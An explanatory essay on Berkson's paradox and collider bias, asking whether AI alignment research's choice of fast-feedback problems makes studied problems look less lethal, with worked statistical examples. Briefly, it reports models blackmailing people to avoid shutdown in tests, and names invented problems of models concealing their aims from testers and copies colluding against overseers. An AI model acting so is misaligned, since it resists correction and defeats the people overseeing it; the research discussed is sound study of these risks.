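# Berkson's paradox and the choice of research problems by tractability

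## What does the argument about tractable and lethal problems claim?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act according to human intentions or values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that most of the field's daily work concerns systems that already exist. Researchers train language models on people's ratings of their answers, test how the models cope with unusual inputs, try to work out what happens inside them (interpretability) and build evaluations of their behaviour. Much of the motivation, though, is the concern that a future AI far more capable than people, with aims its makers never intended, might do irreversible harm.

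Some critics, including several alignment researchers, think the field has picked the wrong problems. They say it works on problems where one can quickly see whether an attempt has succeeded, and that these are not the problems that could kill everyone. The pattern they describe resembles Berkson's paradox, a statistical effect in which two unrelated traits appear correlated within a selected group. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the standard case: two diseases that occur independently can become negatively correlated among hospital patients. Researchers also select their problems, and perhaps that selection alone could make tractable problems seem less likely to be lethal. Whether it could, and whether that would matter, depends on exactly what the critics claim.

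### Feedback, tractability and lethality

A feedback loop in research is a cycle of trying something, seeing what fails, fixing it and trying again. Jan Leike of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). An auditing model tries to provoke bad behaviour by placing the model under test in a scenario, such as one where it can prevent its imminent shutdown only by harming people. A separate judge model then scores the transcript. Several leading models of the time would blackmail people to avoid being switched off, a kind of failure researchers call agentic misalignment. Leike's colleagues added some training examples and prompts aimed at this failure, and the measured rate fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) onward.

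The loop works because somebody can check the result. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that when a person can read a transcript and judge it directly, researchers have ground truth and can iterate towards a fix. They may lose that check with a system smarter than its overseers, because its actions could be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch.

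Fast feedback means learning soon after an attempt whether it worked. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of effort produces. Fast feedback is one cause of tractability but doesn't guarantee it. For example, someone guessing a long password learns immediately that each guess is wrong, but still makes almost no progress. Fast feedback is the cause the critics have in mind, though, so it can stand in for tractability wherever the difference doesn't affect the argument.

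Lethality is how likely a problem is to cause a catastrophe if nobody solves it. Remaining risk is how likely it is to cause one given the work it will in fact receive. A nuclear reactor without cooling would be extremely dangerous, but the remaining risk is small because engineers don't forget to cool reactors. Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) that the two quantities also differ in AI. Company leaders and policymakers can see and understand a legible problem, and are unlikely to release a system until it is solved. An illegible problem would not delay the release, so it could carry a much higher remaining risk than an equally lethal legible one. Dai's argument depends on leaders holding back systems with known problems. One commenter on the post doubted that they would, because the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week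 after the company's chatbot, Grok, had proclaimed itself "MechaHitler". A critic who talks of the problems that will "kill us" could mean either lethality or remaining risk.

### The charge in the critics' own texts

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the harshest version of this charge in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Most of the text is a numbered list of reasons to expect that AI much smarter than people will kill everyone. Near the end, Yudkowsky writes that almost all of the field's researchers are there "to tackle problems on which they can appear to succeed", and to publish a paper claiming success. If that brings funding, he argues, they have no reason to take up something more unpleasant at which they will probably fail. He does not grant that the chosen problems are tractable in the sense of yielding real progress, only that researchers can appear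 to succeed at them. He also thinks the field could not recognise real progress if it occurred.

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, discussed about a dozen proposals, most of them in imagined dialogues with their proponents. He assessed each against one difficulty, which he calls the sharp left turn, when a system's capabilities begin to generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He judges that most of the plans either assume the difficulty away or try to avoid it. He endorses interpretability, though he thinks its practitioners aim too low, and he was "slightly pleasantly surprised" by how many directions had some bearing on the hard part. But weighted by hours of work, he finds that most researchers are not even attempting the problems from which he expects humanity to die.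 He compares this to a pandemic-preparedness effort that ignores the real disaster scenarios and urges people to eat better.

Soares also writes that he considers the problem normally hard, not extraordinarily hard, and that very little effort is going into it. He forecasts "death by problem not assailed". His complaint is about neglect, which fits poorly with the popular version of the argument, in which the lethal problems are the intractable ones.

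The alignment researcher John Wentworth opens *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in a park but searches for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks that most AI safety researchers are similarly working on easy problems that are not plausible bottlenecks to human survival. He attributes this chiefly to selection, because researchers with visible results keep working and get funded, while those without traction leave. He assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems and refers doubters to other texts, including Soares's. He also concedes that his selection model does not show this, and that the easy problems might be the right ones to work on.

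One reviewer of the post pressed that concession, replying that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". In the joke, the drunk is ridiculous because he knows the keys are in the park. If he had no idea where he dropped them, starting under the lamp would be sensible. The comparison therefore works only if somebody already knows where the lethal problems lie, which is a large part of what the two sides dispute.

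People can share the underlying worry without expecting extinction. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) applies it to regulation, arguing that a policy process that waits for evidence will neglect some issues simply because they are difficult to study. It also cites Ren and colleagues, who found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness in AI systems mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. A team that raised its score on such a benchmark would have had quick feedback about the wrong quantity, which is close to what Yudkowsky means by appearing to succeed.

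*Whose Safety?* (2026), a comparison of research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, gives some idea of which problems the safety field studies. It covers 2,182 safety papers published between 2020 and 2025. Interpretability accounts for 34.9% of them, red-teaming (attacking models to find their failures) for 19.3% and alignment training for 18.2%. Automated metrics appear in 93.8%. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, deal with controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. This probably understates such work, since companies and institutes publish much of it on their own websites. The figures are consistent with a preference for work that can be scored quickly. However, they don't measure how lethal the studied problems are, and the largest category, interpretability, is the one that Soares endorses.

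Some researchers who are far more hopeful than Yudkowsky accept part of this criticism. Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned, but says the field has so far faced only the easy version of its main problems. Leike, who finds alignment increasingly solvable, writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode" while they can read and understand what their models produce.

### Three claims that travel together

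At least three separate claims are at work in these texts and in the discussions around them.

- Claim A: among studied problems, the tractable ones are less lethal.
- Claim B: studied problems are less lethal, on average, than unstudied ones.
- Claim C: what researchers learn on studied problems does not carry over to the rest.

Soares's view of how researchers spend their time is mainly a version of claim B. Claim C has been argued the longest. Yudkowsky argues that many problems of a superintelligent system will not appear in weaker, safer ones, so fixes tested on the weaker systems may fail. More recently, *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (March 2026), by the pseudonymous writer plex, argues that making Claude friendlier is a separate achievement from making a superintelligence that people could safely build, and does not bring it about.

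An exchange that Soares reprints shows how people argue over claim C. Stuart Armstrong proposed starting with present-day image classifiers and training them to ask for guidance when a picture is ambiguous. His test case used faces with words on them. In the labelled examples, the expression always matches the word. The classifier is later given a smiling face marked "SAD" and should detect that the examples left open which feature it was supposed to track. Rob Bensinger answered that this is a different problem from making a general AI safe, just as making a bridge safe is a different problem from making an elevator safe. Armstrong's colleague Rebecca Gorman agreed that the big problem is more than a scaled-up version of the small one, but replied that researchers need something they can work on today and that some of the methods may generalise. She called this a hopeful statement, and neither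 side had a test that could settle whether the methods would generalise.

None of these critics explicitly states claim A. People arrive at it by reducing the critics' charge to a slogan about tractable and lethal problems, and it is the claim that Berkson's paradox bears on directly.

Four invented problems are enough to distinguish the claims. Researchers study Flattery (a chatbot tells its users what they want to hear), which an experiment can answer within a day, and Concealment (a model hides its aims from its testers), which takes years to answer. Nobody studies Drift (a system's aims shift over a decade of running a company) or Collusion (many copies of a system side with one another against their overseers).

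Suppose that the two studied problems, Flattery and Concealment, have lethalities of 2% and 20%, that the two unstudied problems, Drift and Collusion, have lethalities of 2% each, and that methods developed on the studied pair also work on the unstudied pair. Claim A is true, since Flattery is the more tractable of the studied problems and the less lethal. Claim B is false, because the studied problems have an average lethality of 11% and the unstudied ones 2%. Claim C is false by assumption. A critic could therefore point to the contrast between Flattery and Concealment even though the field had chosen its problems rather well.

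If both studied problems instead have a lethality of 5% and both unstudied ones 20%, and the methods still carry over, only claim B is true. The field works on the milder problems, but its results also protect against the worse ones. If all four problems have a lethality of 10% and the methods fail on Drift and Collusion, only claim C is true, and half of the danger remains however well the research goes.

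The critics want to conclude that the field's work leaves people exposed to the worst dangers. They need claim C to reach that conclusion, because if C were false, work on the easy problems would also help with the hard ones. Claim B, if true, makes the exposure worse, and claim A adds nothing to the argument. Even if B and C are both true, it doesn't follow that researchers should move to the neglected problems, unless work on those problems would make some progress.

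### Population, sample and odds ratio

Yudkowsky, Soares and Wentworth write about incentives, hard parts and streetlights, but do not mention Berkson. Wentworth discusses selection effects, but he is concerned with which work survives in the field and does not discuss how two traits correlate among the problems that remain. Forum writers who discuss collider bias, the more general name for Berkson's effect, apply it to other subjects. *The Collider Bias Theory of (Not Quite) Everything* covers school sets, jobs, dating and cellmates, and the thread *collider bias as a cognitive blindspot* covers the choice of a meal. No published text seems to connect the paradox with the streetlight charge by name. The statistical reading is therefore a reconstruction, and refuting it would not by itself refute the critics.

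The problem population consists of all the problems whose solution might be needed, whether or not anyone works on them. The studied problems are hardly a random sample of it. Two traits are correlated when one helps to predict the other. The correlation is positive if they tend to occur together and negative if the presence of one makes the other less likely. *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024), a quantum physics paper that borrows the idea from statistics, describes conditioning on a variable as selecting "the cases in which it takes a certain value". Anyone who looks only at studied problems has therefore conditioned on being studied.

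The odds ratio is a convenient measure of association between two yes-or-no traits. In an invented example with 100 problems, each problem is lethal if its lethality is above some threshold and mild otherwise, and researchers study 42 of them.

| Group | Lethal | Mild | Odds of being lethal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems, fast feedback | 25 | 25 | 25/25 = 1 |
| All problems, slow feedback | 25 | 25 | 25/25 = 1 |
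| Studied problems, fast feedback | 20 | 10 | 20/10 = 2 |
| Studied problems, slow feedback | 10 | 2 | 10/2 = 5 |

The odds are the number of lethal problems divided by the number of mild ones. The odds ratio is the odds for fast-feedback problems divided by the odds for slow-feedback problems. A value of 1 means no association, a value below 1 means that fast-feedback problems are less likely to be lethal than slow-feedback ones, and a value above 1 means that they are more likely to be lethal. In the whole population the ratio is 1/1 = 1. Among the studied problems it is 2/5 = 0.4.

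Claim A is thus true of the studied problems, even though feedback and lethality are independent in the population. Claim B is false in the same example, because 30 of the 42 studied problems are lethal (71%), compared with 20 of the 58 unstudied ones (34%).

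## How can selection make two unrelated traits look opposed?

In the invented example of 100 research problems, fast feedback and lethality became correlated only because researchers chose some kinds of problem more often than others. The best-known explanation of this effect concerns hospital patients.

### Berkson's hospital patients

In *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946), Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, warned against reading hospital records as if they were experiments. In a laboratory, a researcher divides healthy animals into two groups, treats one group and counts how many in each fall ill. A doctor can draw up a table that looks the same from hospital records, but the doctor sorts patients who have already fallen ill and never sees the people who stayed at home.

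A fourfold table sorts people into four groups by two yes-or-no traits. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 1,000 have kidney stones and 1,000 have asthma. The diseases are unrelated, so 100 people have both. Over a year, kidney stones send half of the people who have them to hospital, asthma sends a fifth of the people who have it, and a tenth of the whole town goes for some other reason. These risks act independently. Someone with both diseases has a 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% chance of avoiding hospital, and so a 64% chance of going. The same calculation gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55% for someone with only kidney stones and 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% for someone with only asthma.

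| Group | In the town | Chance of going to hospital | In hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney stones and asthma | 100 | 64% | 64 |
| Kidney stones only | 900 | 55% | 495 |
| Asthma only | 900 | 28% | 252 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 10% | 810 |

In the town, 10% of people have asthma, whether or not they have kidney stones. In the hospital, asthma affects 64 of the 559 patients with kidney stones (11%) and 252 of the 1,062 patients without them (24%). The odds ratio is 1 in the town and about 0.42 in the hospital. The rates differ in the hospital because a patient without kidney stones must have come in for some other reason, and asthma is a common one. A doctor who saw only the hospital's patients might mistakenly think that kidney stones protect people from asthma.

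Berkson's example used diabetes and inflammation of the gallbladder. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) gives his figures for a hypothetical population of 10 million in which the two conditions are independent.

| Group | In the population | In hospital | Share in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 3,000 | 28 | 0.93% |
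| Diabetes only | 97,000 | 548 | 0.56% |
| Gallbladder inflammation only | 297,000 | 1,326 | 0.45% |
| Neither | 9,603,000 | 39,036 | 0.41% |

In this population, 3% of people have an inflamed gallbladder, whether or not they have diabetes. Among hospital patients, 4.9% of diabetics have one, compared with 3.3% of the others, an odds ratio of 1.5. This positive correlation may surprise readers who know Berkson's paradox for making traits look opposed. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) also describes Berkson's diseases as positively associated in hospital. People with both conditions go to hospital at more than twice the rate of people with neither, so the combination is unusually common among patients.

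Nguyen and colleagues adapt another of Berkson's hospital samples, drawn from the same population but with different admission rates. In this sample, the correlation is negative. The sign depends on how the two conditions jointly affect admission.

Later writers often simplify the story in a way that guarantees a negative correlation. *Why entanglement?* (2022) describes a ward that treats only patients with symptoms of Virus A or Virus B, two rare infections. Every patient has at least one of them, so anyone without Virus A must have Virus B.

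Others noticed the effect before Berkson. The philosopher Huw Price and the physicist Ken Wharton trace it back to the economist A. C. Pigou in 1911 and the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921. *Taming Entanglement* (Price and Wharton, 2025) is mainly about quantum physics, but it explains the general idea with everyday cases.

### Colliders and explaining away

In a causal diagram of Berkson's example, diabetes and gallbladder inflammation each have an arrow pointing to hospital admission, and no arrow joins the two conditions. Because both arrows point to admission, it is called a collider, which is a variable that two others both influence.

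A common cause, unlike a collider, has arrows leading away from it. Rain, for example, wets both the roof and the road. Over a whole year, wet roofs and wet roads go together, but anyone who looks only at rainy days finds no correlation, because the rain no longer varies. Price and Wharton explain that holding a common cause fixed removes a correlation between its effects, whereas holding a collider fixed often creates one between its causes.

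*Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a collider with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. Three of the four equally likely results ring the bell, and each coin shows heads in two of those three, so someone who hears the bell should give each coin a two-thirds chance of heads. If the first coin then turns out to be heads, the chance for the second falls back to one half, but if the first is tails, the second must be heads.

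Statisticians call that fall explaining away. Evidence for one cause of an event makes another cause less likely, because the first already accounts for the event. Nguyen and colleagues use an example from Cole and colleagues (2010). At a party with 100 guests, 50 eat tainted sandwiches. Ten guests already have the flu, and five of them eat the sandwiches. Everyone who has the flu or eats the sandwiches develops a fever, which makes 55 people.

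A guest with a fever has a 10/55, or 18%, chance of having the flu. If that guest ate the sandwiches, the chance drops to 5/50, or 10%, which is the rate among all the guests. The sandwiches explain the fever, so the fever is no longer evidence of flu. If the guest didn't eat them, the guest must have the flu.

The correlation can persist when fevers have other causes. If 9 of the 45 guests with neither problem also develop a fever, 5 of the 14 feverish guests who avoided the sandwiches have the flu (36%), compared with 10% of the feverish guests who ate them. The odds ratio is 0.2, up from zero when every fever came from the sandwiches or the flu.

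Whether a research problem gets studied can be a collider. Suppose researchers are drawn to problems that give fast feedback and to problems that seem important. If a studied problem gives slow feedback, something else probably attracted people to it, and importance is a good candidate. A studied problem with fast feedback is less likely to be important, because the fast feedback would explain the interest by itself. This reasoning depends on both traits influencing which problems researchers choose.

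### Two hundred grant proposals

In *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Rethinking*, McElreath (2020) applies the effect to research itself. He starts from the common belief that the most newsworthy studies are the least trustworthy, and that the deadlier a finding would be if true, the less likely it is to be true. He argues that this pattern could arise if reviewers care about both newsworthiness and trustworthiness, even if popular topics don't attract worse researchers.

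His simulation gives each of 200 grant proposals a score for newsworthiness and a score for trustworthiness, drawn independently from the same bell curve. A score of 0 is average, and about one proposal in six scores above 1 on a given trait. A panel adds the two scores and funds the top 20 proposals, or a tenth of the total. This is a cut-off rule, meaning the panel accepts every proposal whose combined score passes a threshold.

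Correlation coefficients run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The 200 proposals are generated with no relationship between the two merits, but among the 20 that are funded, the correlation is −0.77.

In the simulation, a proposal with a middling score on one merit can win a grant only if it scores high on the other. One proposal won with 2.05 for newsworthiness and 0.07 for trustworthiness, while another scored 0.33 and 0.53, above average on both, and missed out. Proposals that excel at both also win, but only about one in 40 scores above 1 on each.

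With only 20 funded proposals, another run of the simulation would give a somewhat different number. McElreath's example shows that selection alone could produce a strong negative correlation, so nobody needs to assume that exciting topics attract bad researchers to explain one. It doesn't show whether real newsworthy studies are less trustworthy or, if they are, whether reviewers are the reason.

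A panel can produce this correlation and still choose well. Under this rule, the average funded proposal scores about 1.2 on each merit, far above the average for all proposals. Someone who looked only at the funded proposals would notice the trade-off between the merits but could easily miss that the group does well on both. A critic of alignment research could make the same mistake by arguing that because tractable studied problems are less lethal than other studied ones, studied problems are less lethal than unstudied ones.

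### Real patients and volunteers

The examples of coins, parties and simulated grants show that the effect is possible, but for about thirty years after Berkson's paper nobody demonstrated it in real hospital data. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, quotes a 1974 review whose author thought the effect's practical importance had not yet been established.

Sackett had helped Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues carry out the missing test, published as *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias* (1978). They used household surveys in which interviewers asked random samples of the general population about their illnesses and recent hospital stays, so they could compare everyone surveyed with those who had recently been in hospital. Sackett reports two of these comparisons, covering 2,784 people, of whom 257 had been in hospital in the previous six months.

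| Pair of conditions | Odds ratio, everyone | Odds ratio, recent hospital patients |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory disease; disease of the bones and organs of movement | 1.06 | 4.06 |
| Allergic or metabolic disease; fatigue | 1.89 | 0.37 |

Respiratory disease and bone disease were almost unrelated in the whole survey, but looked strongly linked among the hospital patients. Five of the 17 people with both diseases had been in hospital (29%), compared with 7% to 10% of people with one or neither. Allergic or metabolic disease and fatigue tended to occur together in the whole survey, but looked opposed among the hospital patients. Only one of the 13 people with both had been in hospital (8%), compared with 15% of those with only the disease and 21% of those with only fatigue.

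These figures rest on very few people. One more hospital patient with both fatigue and an allergic or metabolic disease would have doubled the ratio of 0.37. Sackett also chose the two pairs from a larger set as illustrations, so they may be more striking than the rest. The surveys support Berkson's point that hospital data can mislead in either direction, but they are not a reliable measure of how large the distortion usually is.

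Munafò and colleagues looked for the effect in a much larger group, from a long-running study of families in south-west England that began with about 14,500 pregnancies. A smaller project within it covered 1,018 mothers and their children, chosen because they had DNA samples from several ages. Mothers with a university degree were more likely to be in the smaller project (odds ratio 1.86), and mothers who had ever smoked were less likely (odds ratio 0.59).

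The team then compared education with a genetic score that predicts smoking. In the full study, the score had essentially no relationship with having a degree (odds ratio 1.01 per standard deviation of the score). In the smaller group, the odds ratio was 1.20 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.41). One would expect a positive correlation here, because smokers who still ended up in the group would be more likely than other smokers to have a degree.

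The result is weaker than it looks, though. The genetic score barely predicted smoking (1.07) and did not predict membership of the smaller group (1.00), so selection on smoking could have only a slight effect on the score. Chance may explain much of the difference.

### From the selected group to everyone else

A correlation produced by selection still accurately describes the selected group. In the invented town, a hospital doctor could correctly estimate the chance of asthma at 24% for a patient without kidney stones and 11% for a patient with them. The doctor would be wrong to apply those figures to the whole town or conclude that one disease prevents the other.

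Price and Wharton explain the causal mistake with a student called Holly. Ivy College admits people who are either clever or athletic, traits that are unrelated in the general population but negatively correlated among its students. Holly gets top marks but can't catch a ball. If she had been less clever, she would have been no more athletic and would not have got into Ivy College.

They also describe a case where the answer would be different. Suppose a fairy godmother has guaranteed that Holly will get in, one way or another. If Holly had been less clever, she would have had to be athletic to earn her place. The trade-off would then hold for Holly herself, but only because her admission was certain from the start.

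No research problem is guaranteed a place on the field's agenda, so a negative correlation between tractability and lethality among studied problems wouldn't mean that making a problem more tractable makes it less lethal. Concealment, one of the invented problems, takes years to study. Even with a test that gave an answer within a day, a model that hid its aims would be just as dangerous if nobody solved the problem. The test might well reduce the remaining risk, but it would do so by helping researchers solve the problem.

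The same mistake can affect medical advice. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some studies found less of the disease among smokers, and some scientists suggested nicotine might protect people. Britain was mostly testing healthcare workers, who smoke less than the general public, and hospital patients with severe symptoms. Fenton (2020), in *Why most studies into COVID19 risk factors may be producing flawed conclusions*, built a model in which smoking makes no difference and 10% of both smokers and non-smokers have the disease. He assumed the following chances of getting a test.

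| Group | With COVID-19 | Without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 10% | 5% |
| Non-smokers | 25% | 10% |

Among the people who get tested in this model, about 18% of the smokers have the disease, compared with about 22% of the non-smokers. Smoking still looks protective even if it actually raises the risk from 10% to 11%. Fenton chose these testing rates, so the model can't rule out a real benefit from nicotine, but it shows that the raw difference among tested people is poor evidence for one.

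A causal diagram is useful in these cases, but selection can also create a correlation where no causes are involved. Price (2026), in *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias*, takes the binary digits of π and e and assumes that the digits of one reveal nothing about the digits of the other. He then keeps only the positions at which the two digits are not both 1. At those positions, whenever π has a 1, e has a 0. This correlation arises without a collider in the causal sense, because neither digit influenced anything.

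A definition could have the same effect on research problems. If people counted something as an alignment problem only when it was dangerous or easy to measure, those two traits would look opposed among alignment problems, even if they were unrelated among all the things that might go wrong with AI. This would happen even before any researcher decided what to work on.

Selection can also hide a real correlation. Price imagines two rare diseases that occur only in white mice, because both come from faults in the genes for white hair. The diseases are correlated among mice of all colours, but a laboratory that breeds only white mice will miss the connection. So even if tractability and lethality are unrelated among studied problems, they could still be related among all problems.

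The memoir *Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes a dispute from the late 1950s about hardening of the arteries and cancer. Henschen, a well-known professor, had reported from autopsy data that the two conditions tended not to occur together. The memoir's author and the physician Willem van der Linden used a simple numerical example to show that different death rates could produce this pattern among the dead, even if the diseases were unrelated among the living.

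Conn, Snyder and Atterbury (1979), in *The Berkson bias in action*, used autopsies to study cirrhosis of the liver and bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. Autopsies include only people who have died, which should make two deadly diseases appear together less often than they really do. Yet endocarditis was more common in patients with cirrhosis, so selection is unlikely to explain the link.

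This kind of reasoning can sometimes show the direction of a bias, but removing the bias is much harder. Berkson, whom Sackett quotes, saw no ready way to correct the hospital figures without collecting data that would answer the original question directly. For the two diseases, that means surveying the general population. For tractability and lethality, it would mean rating a broad sample of problems on both traits, including problems nobody is working on.

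## Does choosing problems for fast feedback create the correlation by itself?

Choosing problems only for fast feedback does not create the correlation. Among problems with the same feedback speed, researchers who consider only speed pick lethal and mild ones at the same rate, so the share of lethal problems at each speed stays what it was in the population. Berkson's correlation arose because either disease could put a patient in hospital, whereas here only feedback speed affects whether a problem is chosen.

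### The proof, and 1,000 problems

Bayes' rule gives the share of lethal problems among the fast-feedback problems that researchers study:

P(lethal | fast, studied) = P(lethal | fast) × P(studied | fast, lethal) / P(studied | fast)

If the choice depends on feedback alone, researchers study lethal fast problems at the same rate as fast problems in general. The last two terms are then equal and cancel, which leaves P(lethal | fast), the share of all fast problems that are lethal. The same steps work for slow problems, or for any feedback time if feedback is measured in days. The result holds however strongly researchers prefer fast feedback, as long as they study some problems at each level. The proof also doesn't assume that feedback and lethality start out unrelated.

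Suppose that of 1,000 problems, 500 give fast feedback and 100 are lethal, and that the two traits are independent. The table compares two selection rules. Under the first, researchers study 80% of the fast problems and 10% of the slow ones. Under the second, they study every problem that is fast or lethal.

| Group | Population | 80% of fast, 10% of slow | Every fast or lethal problem |
|---|---|---|---|
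| Fast, lethal | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Fast, mild | 450 | 360 | 450 |
| Slow, lethal | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Slow, mild | 450 | 45 | 0 |
| Lethal share of fast problems | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Lethal share of slow problems | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Choosing by feedback alone heavily favors fast problems here, which make up 89% of the studied problems but only half of the population. However, 10% of both fast and slow problems are lethal, so 10% of the 550 unstudied problems are lethal too. Claim A (among studied problems, the tractable ones are less lethal) and claim B (studied problems are less lethal than unstudied ones) therefore both fail.

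Under the either-or rule, claim A is true in the most extreme way, because every slow problem on the agenda is lethal. But the rule is also excellent, because researchers study all 100 lethal problems and leave alone 450 that are not lethal.

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) give the general condition in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*. Applied here, the share of lethal problems at each level of feedback is the same among studied problems as among all problems if, given the level of feedback, whether researchers study a problem is independent of whether it is lethal. They also prove that if a causal diagram doesn't guarantee this independence, no statistical method can recover the shares among all problems from the studied ones alone, however many there are, without further assumptions.

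The condition that researchers care only about feedback is stricter than it may sound. Imagine 400 problems whose experiments are either cheap or expensive and whose failures are either visible or hidden in today's systems, with 100 problems in each of the four combinations. A problem gives fast feedback if its experiments are cheap, its failures are visible, or both. The chance that a problem is lethal depends only on whether its failures are visible. It is 4% if they are visible and 16% if they are hidden. Overall, 8% of the problems with fast feedback are lethal.

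Now suppose researchers choose by cost, studying 75% of the cheap problems and 25% of the expensive ones. Among the fast problems they study, 16 of 175 are lethal, or 9.1%. The share has risen because a studied problem's fast feedback is now more likely to come from cheap experiments, so its failures are more often hidden. Choosing by a cause of fast feedback, rather than by feedback itself, was enough to break the condition. The distortion is small, and it could arise only because visibility already linked feedback to lethality.

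### The odds-ratio rule

A single formula covers every selection rule for two yes-or-no traits. Let p be the chance that researchers study a problem, which may differ between problems with both traits, fast feedback only, lethality only, or neither. Selection multiplies the expected number of problems in each group by that group's p. It therefore multiplies the odds of being lethal by p(both) / p(fast only) for fast problems and by p(lethal only) / p(neither) for slow ones. Dividing the fast odds by the slow odds gives:

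odds ratio among studied problems = odds ratio in the population × [p(both) × p(neither)] / [p(fast only) × p(lethal only)]

Nguyen and colleagues prove this for traits that are independent in the population and note that the same factor applies to traits that are already linked. Jiang and Ding prove the result in a few lines and treat it as well known.

When researchers choose by feedback alone, lethality doesn't affect p, so the factor in the example is (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1) = 1. In the earlier example with 42 studied problems, researchers chose 80% of the problems with both traits, 40% of those with only one and 8% of those with neither. The factor is (0.8 × 0.08) / (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.4, which is the odds ratio found there.

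The factor can equal 1 even if both traits matter. Suppose a slow, mild problem has a 5% chance of being chosen, fast feedback multiplies that chance by 8, and lethality doubles it. A fast, mild problem then has a 40% chance and a slow, lethal one 10%. If a fast, lethal problem has an 80% chance, which is 16 times the original 5%, the factor is (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.4 × 0.1) = 1. So researchers can care about both traits without creating a correlation. A correlation appears when having both traits multiplies the chance by more or less than the product of their separate effects.

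Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, write this with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

log P(studied) = δ₀ + δ₁F + δ₂L + δ₃FL

Here F is 1 for fast feedback and 0 for slow, and L is 1 for lethal and 0 for mild. δ₁ and δ₂ measure the separate effects of the two traits on whether a problem is studied, and δ₃ measures how far the effect of having both differs from the sum of those effects. The log odds ratio among studied problems equals the log odds ratio in the population plus δ₃, so δ₁ and δ₂ don't change it, however large they are.

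For two yes-or-no traits, the theorem only restates the odds-ratio rule, but it also allows F to be a measurement with many values and L to be a count or a score. If danger scores are normally distributed around a straight line with variance σ², selection shifts the slope by δ₃σ². With a standard deviation of 2 points (σ² = 4) and δ₃ = −0.1, a line that is flat in the population would fall by 0.4 points of danger for every extra point of feedback among the selected problems.

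Gkatzionis and colleagues tried the idea on the same study of families in south-west England that Munafò and colleagues had used. A child's sex is determined at random at conception, so it should be unrelated to the mother's education. The full study showed no clear relation between them (a logistic coefficient of −0.018 for having a son). But 35.9% of daughters and 22.0% of sons returned a questionnaire at about age 20, and children of more educated mothers were more likely to return it. Among those who returned it, the coefficient was 0.116, a shift of 0.134, which is close to the estimated δ₃ of 0.133.

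The two numbers match closely partly because they come from the same families. The other traits are more informative. All six maternal traits the team examined predicted who returned the questionnaire, but only two, education and smoking, showed clear evidence of an interaction with the child's sex. The other four associations shifted little, so it would have been wrong to infer a serious distortion for those traits just because they and the child's sex both affected participation.

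The rule guarantees only that the odds ratio stays the same. Suppose that there are 500 fast problems, 4% of them lethal, and 500 slow ones, 16% of them lethal. Researchers choose by lethality alone, studying half of the lethal problems and 5% of the mild ones. Among the studied problems, 10 of the 34 fast ones (29%) and 40 of the 61 slow ones (66%) are lethal. The odds ratio is 0.22 both before and after selection. But slow problems were four times as likely as fast ones to be lethal in the population, and are only a little over twice as likely among the studied problems. Choosing by feedback speed alone would also preserve the percentages of fast and slow problems that are lethal.

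### Which selection rules create a correlation

Rules for choosing problems differ in how they combine the two traits. The chances in this table are invented, and the last column gives the factor by which each rule multiplies the odds ratio.

| Selection rule | Neither | Fast only | Lethal only | Both | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alone | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% | 1 |
| Two separate standards | 6% | 24% | 18% | 72% | 1 |
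| Either trait is enough | 10% | 64% | 55% | 82% | 0.23 |
| Points for each trait | 10% | 50% | 40% | 80% | 0.40 |
| Bonus for both | 10% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 2.0 |
| Fast attracts, lethal repels | 50% | 90% | 20% | 60% | 1.67 |

Suppose a proposal must meet two separate standards, each judged independently by a different reviewer. One reviewer judges feedback and passes 80% of fast problems and 20% of slow ones. The other judges lethality and passes 90% of lethal problems and 30% of mild ones. A problem's chance of passing both is the product of the two rates, so selection creates no correlation between the traits. Two minimum scores don't create one either. If every studied problem must score at least 4 out of 10 on feedback and at least 4 out of 10 on importance, a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other.

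An either-or rule lets one trait make up for the lack of the other. In the table, fast feedback has a 60% chance of attracting researchers, lethality has a 50% chance, and something else has a 10% chance, all independently. Computer scientists call this pattern a noisy-OR. In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) prove that two independent causes are negatively correlated among cases where their effect has occurred exactly when, in this example's terms, p(both) × p(neither) is less than p(fast only) × p(lethal only). They add that a noisy-OR always meets this condition.

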